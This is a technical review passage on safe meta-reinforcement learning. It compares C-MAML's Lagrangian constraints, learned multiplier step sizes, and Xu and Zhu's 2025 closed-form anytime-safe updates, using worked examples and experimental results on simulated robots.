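A constraint on the meta-policy's own cost would at least apply to the first batch. Xu and Zhu, who later compared their method with Meta-CPO on speed and safety, impose such a constraint for every task. In the example with a starting cost of 19, it would rule out the meta-policy during training, before an agent ran it on a new task.

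## 2024: C-MAML and Lagrangian constraints on the starting policy

Constrained MAML (C-MAML), which Daaboul and colleagues published in 2024, limits the cost of the meta-policy as well as that of the adapted policies. It enforces both limits with Lagrange multipliers and omits the inner-loop derivatives that Meta-CPO computes. Omitting the derivatives simplifies meta-training but makes the meta-gradient less accurate. The multipliers can also take several updates to adjust to an unsafe task.

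### Two constraints in the outer loop

The inner loop runs TRPO-Lagrangian. Each sampled task i has its own copy of the policy and its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. After a few updates, the copy has the adapted parameters $\theta'_i$. The outer loop then looks for the starting parameters θ that solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{R,i}(\theta'_i)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{C,i}(\theta'_i)\right]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{C,i}(\theta)\right]\le d$$

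The first constraint is much the same as Meta-CPO's. The second applies to the meta-policy itself. Each constraint has its own multiplier, λ for the adapted policies and η for the meta-policy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda,\eta)=\mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{R,i}(\theta'_i)\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{C,i}(\theta'_i)\right]-d\right)-\eta\left(\mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{C,i}(\theta)\right]-d\right)$$

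The algorithm updates θ to increase this quantity. It raises λ when the average cost of the adapted policies is too high, and η when the meta-policy's cost is too high.

All tasks in C-MAML share the same dynamics, so it does not cover a robot that has to adapt to a heavier load. The general formulation allows each task its own cost function and limit, but the final version uses the same cost function and limit for all tasks. Daaboul and colleagues justify this by noting that some constraints belong to the robot rather than the task, such as the constraint that it must not damage itself by twisting a joint too far.

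Both outer constraints are averages over tasks, so a method can satisfy both even if every adaptation to one of the tasks exceeds the cost limit. In the toy case from the start of the report, a robot stops at a position θ, and the goal is at 1 in task A and −1 in task B. The cost is 10(1 − |θ|) and the limit is 5. The best starting positions that satisfy both constraints are 0.5 and −0.5. At 0.5, the meta-policy's cost is exactly 5 on both tasks, so an inner multiplier that starts at zero stays at zero, and the first update ignores cost. That update moves the robot to 0.75 in task A, where the cost is 2.5, and to −0.25 in task B, where the cost is 7.5. The average is 5, so neither outer multiplier rises.

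A positive inner multiplier would prevent the violation in task B, but a multiplier above 0.15 would push the robot away from both the hazard and the goal on the other side of it.

### Leaving out the derivative of the inner loop

By the chain rule, the gradient of the outer objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial\theta'_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla J_{R,i}(\theta'_i)-\lambda\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta'_i)\big)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta)\right]$$

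The matrix $\partial\theta'_i/\partial\theta$ is the derivative of the inner loop, which Meta-CPO computes factor by factor. C-MAML uses first-order MAML, a shortcut that Finn and colleagues introduced along with the original method. It replaces the matrix with the identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla J_{R,i}(\theta'_i)-\lambda\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta'_i)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla J_{C,i}(\theta)\right]$$

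To estimate the first term, the program runs each adapted policy for a batch of episodes and computes an ordinary policy gradient in which each episode's score is its return minus λ times its cost. It averages these gradients over the tasks and applies the result to θ, without needing a record of the inner updates.

First-order MAML assumes that any change in the starting policy carries over in full to the adapted policy, which can lead to a worse meta-policy. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1 in one task and −1 in another, and the return falls off 1.6 times as steeply in the second task. With a step size of 0.5, one inner update covers half the distance to the best value in the first task and 80% in the second. Because adaptation corrects more of a bad start in the second task, the best meta-policy is closer to the first task's optimum, at 0.59. First-order MAML ignores this difference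 and settles at 0.22.

Collecting more episodes would not close this gap, which is why *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls the bias of first-order MAML irreducible. The bias may still be harmless in some problems, and *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives conditions under which the error does not affect convergence.

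The shortcut keeps some of what makes MAML work. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) expands the gradient for small inner steps and finds two leading terms. One improves average performance across tasks, as ordinary joint training does. The other makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree, so a step based on one batch also helps on the next. Full MAML has the same two terms, with twice as much weight on the second.

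Daaboul and colleagues say that the shortcut loses little performance, but the original evidence comes from image classification. Finn and colleagues found that first-order MAML was nearly as accurate as the full method on the MiniImagenet benchmark and made computation about 33% faster. They suggest that the second derivatives may be close to zero because the kind of network they used is almost linear over short distances. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023), which applies meta-learning to route planning, notes the lack of similar evidence in reinforcement learning. Its training method uses second derivatives at first, when the approximate gradient is most likely to point in the wrong direction, and drops them later.

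In reinforcement learning, the shortcut also drops the part of the meta-gradient that rewards useful exploration, which *MAME* (2019) separates from the rest. In C-MAML, only η directly affects the meta-policy's own behaviour, and it makes that behaviour safer but not more informative. A meta-policy that keeps well away from every obstacle might learn little from its first batch about how to pass them.

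The η term does not depend on the approximation because it applies to the meta-policy before any inner update, so there is no inner loop to differentiate.

### What the shared cost critic adds

C-MAML estimates costs with a critic, a neural network $V_C(s)$ that predicts expected future cost from a state $s$. The program keeps one cost critic for all tasks. For each task, it trains a copy alongside the policy and uses the result in an update of the shared critic. The reward critic starts from random parameters on every task.

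Sharing the cost critic across tasks makes sense because they all have the same cost function. If the robot can sense nearby obstacles, the critic can learn that a hazard straight ahead is dangerous wherever the goal is. An agent on a new task can then estimate which actions are costly as early as its first batch, when it has no trained estimate of which are rewarding.

The critic also supplies the gradient for η. Suppose that in some state, turning left leads to an expected cost of 2 and turning right to a cost of 8, and the meta-policy does each half the time. The value of the state is 5, so the cost advantages are −3 and +3, and the program makes turning left more likely. The gradient of the meta-policy's cost has the form

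$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,A_C(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $A_C$ is the cost advantage, estimated with the critic.

Daaboul and colleagues print this term with $V_C(s_t)$ in place of the advantage, which cannot be right. In the example, both turns would then get a weight of 5, so their effects would cancel and the average gradient would be zero. Since η made a difference in their experiments, their code probably uses a quantity that depends on the action.

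It is also unclear whether the shared critic predicts the meta-policy's cost. The method's diagram indicates that the critic is trained on episodes from the initial policies, but the pseudocode computes the critic's meta-gradient after the inner updates, as it does for the policy. A critic trained as in the pseudocode would learn to predict the costs of adapted policies. If those policies are safer than the meta-policy, the critic would underestimate the meta-policy's cost, and η would stop rising too soon.

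Daaboul and colleagues present C-MAML as a way to ensure safety during and after meta-training. But the meta-policy and the cost critic start from random parameters, so the constraint offers little protection in the first rounds.

### Why multipliers lag in a short inner loop

A multiplier's delayed response mainly causes oscillation in long training runs, but when there are only a few updates, the main problem is that the multiplier may not get high enough in time.

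Suppose the cost limit is 5, the measured cost on a new task is 15, and the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.05. Each batch raises the multiplier by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the multiplier must reach 2 before safe behaviour gives a higher penalised return than unsafe behaviour, the agent has to collect four batches above the limit before its first policy update with that multiplier. This assumes the cost stays at 15. If the penalties from smaller multipliers lower it to 10, the multiplier rises by only 0.25 per batch and takes longer to reach 2.

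Some early updates may even make the policy less safe. Common implementations divide the objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, to keep update sizes steady. This gives cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ) in the policy gradient. When λ is 0.5, cost has one third of the weight and reward has two thirds. If the fastest way to earn reward is through the hazards, the agent can get better at crossing them while λ is still rising.

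A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the multiplier more sensitive to noise. With a step size of 0.2, one batch with a cost of 15 raises the multiplier to 2, but a batch that happens to have a measured cost of 25 raises it to 4. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots in Safety Gym, larger step sizes reduced and eventually removed the oscillations in cost, but returns fell because the multiplier swung between extremes. With a coefficient of 0.2, their proportional term would add 2 to the multiplier as soon as the agent measured a cost 10 above the limit.

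### Starting the multiplier from a learned value

C-MAML shortens the delay in another way. In Daaboul and colleagues' diagram, each task's multiplier $\lambda_i$ starts from the outer multiplier λ, which carries over from earlier tasks. If λ is 2, the first update in the example already uses the full penalty weight.

However, the agent has to collect its first batch with the meta-policy before it can use the multiplier λ, so only η affects how safe that batch is.

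A high starting multiplier also applies to tasks that don't need it. If the measured cost on an easy task is 1, a multiplier that starts at 2 falls by 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2 per batch. It reaches zero after ten batches, the whole fine-tuning period in Daaboul and colleagues' experiments. On the difficult task, the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above 5, so it goes past 2 and penalises cost too heavily. Stooke and colleagues note that a multiplier can drift away from the best value even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

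The outer loop raises or lowers the Lagrange multiplier λ according to the average excess cost of the adapted policies. It does not calculate how a different starting value would have changed the costs during adaptation, so it doesn't choose λ to be a good starting value. The method uses the same λ as the penalty weight in the outer objective and as the initial penalty weight on every new task, although the two purposes may require different values.

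A single learned Lagrange multiplier works best if all tasks need about the same value. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the best value varies. They trained policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 constant multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each. The best value depended strongly on the task and on the cost limit.

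In general, differences in reward scale explain part of this variation. If all rewards are ten times as large, the best multiplier is too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which makes 1 a natural starting value for the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues used that correction, and the best multiplier still varied. Their tasks included different robots and goals, so they probably needed a wider range of multipliers than the layouts in the C-MAML experiments. But a multiplier learned for one cost limit may well be wrong for another, even with the same robot.

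Even a well-chosen multiplier may not keep cost within the limit. Spoor and colleagues also compared the best constant multiplier for each task with the usual update rule, at two cost limits per task. Average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 cases with the constant multiplier and in four with the usual rule, which started the multiplier at 1 and used a step size of 0.035. They warn that individual runs can violate the limit even when a method meets it on average. Each run lasted 35 million steps, far longer than any inner loop.

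The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives similar advice in *Lagrangian Methods*. The agent may earn little reward if the starting value or the step size is too large, and it may violate the constraint if either is too small. Users usually have to set both by hand.

### Learning the multiplier's step size

The multiplier's step size can also be learned. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents MetaL, a method that adjusts the step size while the agent trains, one task at a time.

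In each round, the program updates the multiplier λ with the current step size. It then updates the policy and a critic that predicts future reward minus λ times future cost. Finally, it measures the critic's prediction error on experience held back from these updates, and changes the step size in the direction that would have made this error smaller. It can calculate that direction because the step size affects the multiplier, which affects the critic.

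Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four simulated control problems (a cart with a pole and three walking robots), using 20,000 episodes per task and eight seeds. They varied the difficulty of the constraints, and in some versions no policy could solve the task within the limit. The table gives averages over all versions. The highest possible return is 1,000, and the excess is measured in average violations per episode.

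| Method | Return | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| Lagrangian, fixed step size | 648 | 0.17 |
| MetaL, learned step size | 921 | 0.24 |

The learned step size recovered nearly all of the lost reward, but with more violations than the fixed step size. This is consistent with the method's purpose, since Calian and colleagues designed it for soft constraints, such as a target for energy use, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic.

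Two runs with the cart help explain the result. In one, the limit was achievable, and the step size grew while violations were frequent and shrank once the cost came close to the limit. In the other, the limit was not achievable, and the step size fell almost to zero. The multiplier then stayed nearly constant, and the agent kept improving its return while violating the constraint. That compromise may be sensible when the constraint limits energy use, but not when it limits collisions.

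MetaL does not solve the problem of short adaptation, because its multiplier starts at zero on every task and MetaL needs a long training run to learn the step size. The underlying algorithm also reacts slowly because, as *ReLOAD* (2023) explains, it calculates violations from costs stored throughout training, while other Lagrangian methods use the latest policy. If the policy suddenly becomes unsafe, costs from older, safer episodes can hide the change for a while.

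A meta-learning method could learn the step size on earlier tasks and apply it from the first update on a new one. It would probably need a different objective, because a critic can predict costs accurately even while the agent incurs high costs. Total excess cost over the inner loop would be a more direct measure.

### Experiments with the mobile robot

Daaboul and colleagues tested C-MAML on a simulated mobile robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The main environment has 106 tasks, each with its own positions for the robot, the goal, ten hazards and ten vases. In most tasks, obstacles block the robot's direct path to the goal.

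The main experiment, described earlier, compared four starting policies, and C-MAML stayed close to the cost limit of 5 on average. Both C-MAML's inner loop and the pretrained policy used TRPO-Lagrangian, and fine-tuning lasted ten iterations on each task.

A second experiment used CPO for the inner loop, with a cost limit of 10. The pattern was similar, and C-MAML's average cost stayed within the limit. This supports the claim that the framework can work with different constrained algorithms. The two experiments do not show which algorithm is better, because they used different limits.

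To test the constraint on the meta-policy, Daaboul and colleagues compared the full method with a version that kept η at zero. During meta-training, the learned η gave the agent a safer margin and avoided the swings in cost seen without it. During fine-tuning, both versions occasionally exceeded the limit. The comparison suggests that this constraint is useful, but it does not separate the effect of the learned starting multiplier from the rest of the method.

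The results are less informative about new tasks. The fine-tuning curves average over all the tasks in the environment, and Daaboul and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test tasks, so the meta-policy may have trained on many of the layouts it was tested on. This makes the test easier than Meta-CPO's, where the test layouts came from different ranges.

In an easier environment, with one vase and about ten hazards, C-MAML adapted faster than the random and pretrained policies. It was less safe than its low costs suggest, because its average cost started above the limit of 0.75 and fell to the limit only after ten fine-tuning updates. The outer loop is supposed to keep the meta-policy within that limit.

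### Individual tasks behind the average

Daaboul and colleagues also report the costs of every policy during fine-tuning on two randomly selected tasks, numbers 122 and 233. Fine-tuning takes ten updates, which gives eleven policies including the starting one. The table summarises these results for a limit of 5.

| Task | Starting policy | Policies above the limit | Average cost of the 11 policies | Final return |
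|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | C-MAML | 5 of 11 | 4.6 | 2.70 |
| 122 | Pretrained | 5 of 11 | 5.7 | 2.39 |
| 122 | Random | 5 of 11 | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| 233 | C-MAML | 10 of 11 | 13.6 | 2.10 |
| 233 | Pretrained | 11 of 11 | 44.4 | 0.06 |
| 233 | Random | 1 of 11 | 1.3 | 0.53 |

On task 122, C-MAML started at a cost of 2.9. Its violations were small, with a highest cost of 6.0, compared with 14.7 from the pretrained start and 23.0 from the random one. All three starts led to five policies above the limit, so the number of violations alone does not show this difference.

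On task 233, the C-MAML meta-policy began at a cost of 9.9, almost twice the limit. The cost was 31.2 after three updates and 28.0 after seven. Only the last policy was within the limit, with a measured cost of zero and the highest return of the three. This was a success if only the final policy matters, but a real robot would have had to run ten unsafe policies before reaching it.

C-MAML was still much safer than the pretrained policy on this task, and it earned far more reward than either the pretrained policy or the random start. The random start had lower costs than C-MAML, but its return was negative for most of the run, so the robot probably avoided the hazards because it didn't approach the goal.

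The two tasks show that an average close to the limit can include tasks on which nearly every policy is unsafe, but they are too few to show how often adaptation goes as badly as it did on task 233. The outer constraint allows even the starting policy to be unsafe on some tasks. A cost of 9.9 on task 233 is acceptable if its costs on other tasks are low enough to bring the average down to 5.

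## 2025: closed-form updates that stay safe at every step

Meta-SRL, Meta-CPO and C-MAML all limit averages over tasks, so an agent using any of them may exceed the cost limit while it adapts. At NeurIPS in December 2025, Xu and Zhu presented a method that aims to keep every policy within the limit on every task. Meta-training looks for a starting policy that meets the limit on all the tasks. On a new task, each update improves the policy while keeping it within the limit. The updated policy has an explicit formula, so the program doesn't have to differentiate through a numerical solver as Meta-CPO does.

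### Keeping the penalty that CPO dropped

The idealised version of CPO is safe because it limits an upper bound on the next policy's cost. The practical version drops the penalty in that bound to allow larger steps, and loses the guarantee. Xu and Zhu keep a penalty. For a current policy π and a single cost limit d, their formula solves the problem

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \bar A_R(\pi')-\lambda\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)$$

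$$\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi')+\lambda_C\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le d$$

where $\bar A_R(\pi')$ is the average reward advantage $A_R^{\pi}$ of the actions that π′ chooses in the states that π visits, and $L_C(\pi')$ is the same cost surrogate that CPO uses. If λ and $\lambda_C$ are large enough, the objective divided by 1−γ is a lower bound on the rise in return, and the left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the cost of π′.

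The bounds go back to a method without cost limits. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, proved that

$$J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\bar A_R(\pi')}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,p_{\min}}\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest size an advantage can have, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest frequency with which any policy visits any state, with later visits discounted. The 2025 method uses the weights

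$$\lambda=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \lambda_C=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_{C,\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which have the same form, with a factor α in place of $1/p_{\min}$.

This penalty grows with the KL divergence itself, rather than with its square root as in CPO's bound. Halving a small step cuts the divergence to about a quarter but only halves the predicted gain in reward. So if the policy is below its cost limit and some change would raise the reward, the predicted gain from a small enough version of that change exceeds the penalty.

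### A formula for the new policy

The solution multiplies each old action probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 in each state:

$$\pi'(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R^{\pi}(s,a)-u\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)}{\eta}\right),\qquad \eta=\lambda+(1-\gamma)\,u\,\lambda_C$$

The number u is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily cost is penalized. With several cost limits, each has its own multiplier, and the formula contains a sum over them. A larger η makes all the factors closer to 1, so the policy changes less.

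For a fixed weight $u$, the problem can be solved separately in each state by choosing the probabilities π′(a) that maximise the average of $A_R-uA_C$ minus η times the KL divergence. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another does not increase this objective, so $A_R-uA_C-\eta\ln(\pi'/\pi)$ must be the same for all actions. Solving for π′ gives the exponential formula.

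Suppose an episode consists of one choice between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action has a cost of 1 and earns 1 more in reward than the safe action, which has a cost of 0. The expected cost therefore equals the probability of taking the risky action, which starts at 0.10. For simplicity, η stays at 1.

Without a cost limit, the update multiplies the risky action's weight by e, from 0.10 to 0.27, while the safe action's weight stays at 0.90. After rescaling, the risky action's probability is 0.23. If the limit is 0.15, the risky action's weight can rise only to 0.159, a factor of 1.59. That factor has to equal exp(1 − u), so u is about 0.54.

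At the next update, the policy is exactly at the limit. The multiplier is now 1, so the reward and cost terms cancel and the policy does not change. Xu and Zhu's rule computes the right multiplier before the agent acts, whereas a Lagrangian method that started its multiplier at zero would have run the policy with a cost of 0.23 before the multiplier began to rise.

Xu and Zhu argued in 2024 that MAML takes a single gradient step on each batch of episodes, which may not be enough to find a good policy. Their update solves the whole surrogate problem with the same amount of data.

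### Finding the price

To find u, the program substitutes the formula for π′ into the Lagrangian. This leaves the dual problem, which has the price as its only variable:

$$\min_{u\ge0}\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R^{\pi}(s,a)-uA_C^{\pi}(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right]+(1-\gamma)\,u\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The function is convex, and its slope depends on how far the cost bound lies below the limit at the current Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier has to rise if the bound is above the limit, and fall if the bound is below the limit and the multiplier is positive. In the example, a multiplier of 0 gives a cost of 0.23 and a multiplier of 1 gives 0.10, so the right multiplier is between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.5 gives 0.155, which is slightly above the limit, and a few more trials lead to 0.54.

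A policy network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual problem has only one variable per constraint. Solving it uses only the old batch, so the agent doesn't need to run any policies. Xu and Zhu show that a finite solution exists under mild conditions.

The example has had no cost penalty so far, because a single decision cannot lead the agent into unfamiliar states. If we add one, with λ = 1 and $\lambda_C$ = 5, the first update stops at a probability of 0.129, where the penalty uses up the rest of the allowance. The multiplier on the cost constraint is only 0.29, but η rises from 1 to about 2.5, so the multiplier acts partly by slowing every change. The next two updates reach 0.145 and 0.1495. The policy approaches the limit from below without crossing it, but needs extra batches to do so.

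### Why meta-training needs no Hessian

The outer loop must compute how changing the meta-policy would change the adapted policies. A MAML step contains the gradient of the return, so differentiating the step produces second derivatives. Xu and Zhu's formula instead contains advantages, which are differences between expected values, so differentiating it produces only first derivatives.

Let the meta-policy be a softmax, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(f_\theta(s,a))$ for some network $f_\theta$. The adapted policy is then a softmax of

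$$f_\theta(s,a)+\frac{1}{\eta}\left(A_R^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)-u\,A_C^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right)$$

and the program can differentiate this expression term by term. The price also depends on θ, but there is only one price per cost limit, so this adds at most a small system of equations.

The formula avoids computation that the 2024 method needed. For neural-network policies, that method used a numerical search for the best parameters. The gradient of the surrogate objective is zero at the solution, and differentiating that condition gives a matrix of second derivatives, which the program had to invert approximately with the conjugate gradient method. Meta-CPO requires similar work at each inner step.

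For robots with continuous actions, the update is closed-form only in a limited sense. The rescaling factor is an integral over all possible actions, which rarely has a formula, so the program has to approximate it or sample from the new policy in some other way. The update also needs an advantage for every action the agent might take, and a critic network has to estimate these advantages because most of the actions do not occur in the batch.

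### How feasibility carries over from one update to the next

Xu and Zhu prove their anytime safety guarantee by induction. If the current policy is feasible on the new task, keeping it unchanged satisfies the constraint in the update problem, because the predicted change in cost and the KL divergence are then both zero. At least one policy therefore satisfies the constraint. Solving the update problem returns a policy whose cost bound is within the limit, and its true cost is no higher than that bound, so the next policy is feasible too.

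The same reasoning applies to reward. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an objective value of zero, so the best solution's value is at least zero and the return never falls. The agent can then run the new policy for a batch, recompute the advantages and update again, and the same argument holds for every update.

Idealised CPO has the same property on a single task if it is given a feasible initial policy. Xu and Zhu add a meta-policy that is feasible on every task, so the agent can safely collect its first batch of data on a new task.

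The guarantee of safety at every step no longer holds if the starting policy is infeasible. In the example with $\lambda_C$ = 5 and a limit of 0.15, suppose the risky action starts with probability 0.20. Lowering that probability reduces the expected cost but adds a penalty, so the bound can only fall to about 0.185, which is still above the limit. The update problem therefore has no solution, even though a policy that never takes the risky action would be completely safe.

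Anytime safety can also prevent an agent from reaching a good policy. In the toy case, a robot stops at a position between −1 and 1, with a hazard at 0, and a start at 0.5 is just within the cost limit on both tasks. If the goal is at −1, the robot has to get past the hazard. When the policy is a single number and each update changes it only slightly, every route to the goal includes infeasible policies, so a safe update rule would leave the robot at 0.5 permanently.

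A policy that spreads its probability over many stopping positions can avoid this trap. Xu and Zhu's formula could gradually move probability from 0.5 to −1 without putting any on the positions in between. This works only if the starting policy already gives some probability to stopping near −1, because the formula multiplies existing probabilities and so leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

### One starting policy for every task

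Meta-training solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{R,i}(\pi'_i)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\pi_\theta)\le d_i+\delta\ \text{ for every task } i$$

where $\pi'_i$ is the policy after one update on task i and δ is an excess that the designer chooses to allow. Strict safety requires δ = 0.

This constraint applies to each task separately, whereas C-MAML limits the meta-policy's cost only on average. Ni and Kamgarpour describe a training procedure in which each iteration computes its gradient on the task where the current policy violates the constraint most.

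Strict safety is impossible if no policy is feasible on all the tasks. In the earlier example, where the hole is on the robot's right in task A and on its left in task B, the robot falls at least half the time on one of the tasks, whatever the policy. With a limit of 0.3 falls per episode, δ must be at least 0.2. A sensor that detected the hole would solve the problem, because the policy could then depend on what the robot senses.

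Training can also miss a task, because the constraint applies to every task in the distribution but a program can check only the tasks it samples. If 1% of tasks have an unusual hazard, a sample of 100 tasks will contain none of them about 37% of the time. The meta-policy may then be infeasible on those tasks, and the induction would have no base case.

### The trade-off between safety and reward

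Xu and Zhu's main theorem compares the adapted policy with a demanding standard, the best policy for each task. Earlier theory often compared a learned meta-policy with the best possible one, but Xu and Zhu pointed out in 2024 that even the best meta-policy may adapt poorly. In the toy case without a cost limit, MAML's best starting point is 0, and one step takes each robot halfway to its goal, with a return of −0.125. The gap to the best meta-policy is zero, but each robot's return is still 0.125 below the optimum for its task.

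The theorem has a parameter ε, which the designer chooses between 0 and $2\lambda_C R$, where R measures how widely the tasks differ. The allowed excess in meta-training is then $\delta=2\lambda_C R-\varepsilon$. If meta-training finds the exact solution of its problem, the policies after one update satisfy

$$J_{C,i}(\pi'_i)\le d_i+2\lambda_C R-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every task } i$$

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{R,i}(\pi'_i)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_{R,i}(\pi^*_{i,\varepsilon})\right]-\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon$$

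Here $\pi^*_{i,\varepsilon}$ is the best policy for task i among those with a safety margin of at least ε. $\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon$ is the variance of the tasks. The 2024 paper defined this variance, for tasks without cost limits, as the smallest mean squared distance from one common policy to the best policy for each task. It closely resembles the task-similarity measure in Khattar and colleagues' bounds. R is presumably the largest of the distances from the common policy, because the cost bound holds for every task and R therefore has to cover the worst one.

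Suppose the cost limit is 5 and $2\lambda_C R$ is 2. If the designer sets ε = 2, no adapted policy exceeds the limit, but the theorem compares its reward only with that of the best policy that costs at most 3. With ε = 0, the comparison is with the true optimum, but the cost may reach 7 on any task. With ε = 1, the cost may reach 6, and the comparison is with the best policy that costs at most 4. The possible excess over the limit and the tightening of the comparison policy's limit always add up to $2\lambda_C R$, which shrinks only if the tasks are more alike or the penalty is smaller.

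The factor of 2 comes from adding a penalty to a cost estimate that may already be too high. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the meta-policy and a good policy for the task. Estimating the good policy's cost from the meta-policy's data can overstate it by up to $\lambda_C D$, and the update then adds a penalty of $\lambda_C D$. The cost bound for a good policy may therefore be $2\lambda_C D$ above its true cost. The program can still choose that policy if its margin is at least $2\lambda_C D$, but may reject it if the margin is smaller, even though the policy is safe.

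Meta-training is nonconvex, so a program may never find the exact solution that the theorem assumes. The 2024 analysis accounted for this with a separate training-error term, which depends on a further assumption about how the gradient relates to the remaining shortfall from the optimum. An inexact solution weakens only the comparison of rewards, because any meta-policy that is feasible on every task is enough for anytime safety, regardless of its reward.

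### How large the penalties are

All the guarantees require λ and $\lambda_C$ to be large enough, and $\lambda_C$ grows with the square of 1/(1−γ). The table shows the effect of $\lambda_C$ when the largest cost advantage is 1 and the policy's cost is 5 below its limit. The last two columns give the highest probability an action can reach starting from 0.10, if the change does not affect the predicted cost and the margin stays at 5.

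| γ | α | Penalty weight $\lambda_C$ | Largest KL divergence per update | After 1 update | After 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 180 | 0.028 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19,800 | 0.00025 | 0.107 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,980,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.1007 | 0.11 |

With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the agent can change its behaviour completely within 15 updates, but with γ = 0.99 and α = 100, its behaviour hardly changes. An α of 100 isn't extreme if α has the same origin as the factor $1/p_{\min}$ in the 2024 bound. The states' visit frequencies add up to 1, so with 100 states the lowest frequency is at most 0.01, and $1/p_{\min}$ is at least 100.

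That origin would create another problem for safe learning. The 2024 analysis assumes that every policy visits every state, including unsafe ones, with at least some minimum frequency $p_{\min}$. This holds, for example, if episodes can begin in any state. But the more rarely an agent enters unsafe states, the smaller $p_{\min}$ becomes and the larger the penalty has to be.

The trade-off in the main theorem also gets worse. At γ = 0.99 and α = 1, $2\lambda_C$ is 39,600. With a limit of 25, strict safety requires a comparison policy whose cost is at most 25 − 39,600R. Costs cannot be negative, so R can be at most about 0.0006. If each task's best policy always picks a single action in each state, a common starting policy would have to pick that action about 99.94% of the time.

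Xu and Zhu state that each update is safe if λ is properly selected. A designer who wants visible progress in 15 updates on a long-horizon task will probably have to choose smaller penalties than the theory requires. The update then becomes a cautious heuristic, much as CPO did when it replaced its penalty with a trust region. It still improves on CPO by keeping some penalty in the cost constraint and starting from a feasible policy.

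### When the advantages are estimates

The induction also assumes that the program uses the correct cost advantages for the new task. In the one-decision example, the risky action costs 1 more than the safe one. Suppose the agent applies no penalty and estimates this difference as only 0.6. It predicts that raising the action's probability from 0.10 to 0.183 will bring the cost to the limit of 0.15. The true cost is 0.183, so the agent runs an infeasible policy and starts the next update from it.

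Errors of this size are likely with small batches. In 20 episodes with one decision each, an agent that takes the risky action 10% of the time will take it twice on average, and in 12% of batches it will never take it. In those batches, the agent gets no direct evidence of the action's cost on the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the guarantee assumes a known test task.

### Experiments on six simulated robots

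Xu and Zhu tested the method on three locomotion problems (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot) and three collision-avoidance problems (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). The baselines were Meta-CPO, MAML with a penalty on cost, and Meta-CRPO, which uses CRPO for its inner loop.

They measured safety by the highest expected cost on any test task, whereas Daaboul and colleagues plotted the average over tasks. The maximum suits the claim that the method is safe on every task, because a single unsafe task is enough to raise it.

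Meta-training lasted 300 iterations on Half-Cheetah and 500 on Point-Circle, and in each test the agent was updated 15 times on new tasks. Xu and Zhu report that their method stayed strictly within the cost limits and earned higher rewards than the baselines across the benchmarks. The plotted maximum costs in testing ranged from about 9.5 to 12.5 on Half-Cheetah and from about 5 to 25 on Point-Circle. The much wider range on Point-Circle suggests that the choice of method probably matters more there.

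The test curves are better evidence of anytime safety than the training curves. During meta-training, Xu and Zhu measured the policy after one update, so the training curves do not show whether the meta-policy itself was feasible. The test curves begin before the first update and include every policy the agent runs.

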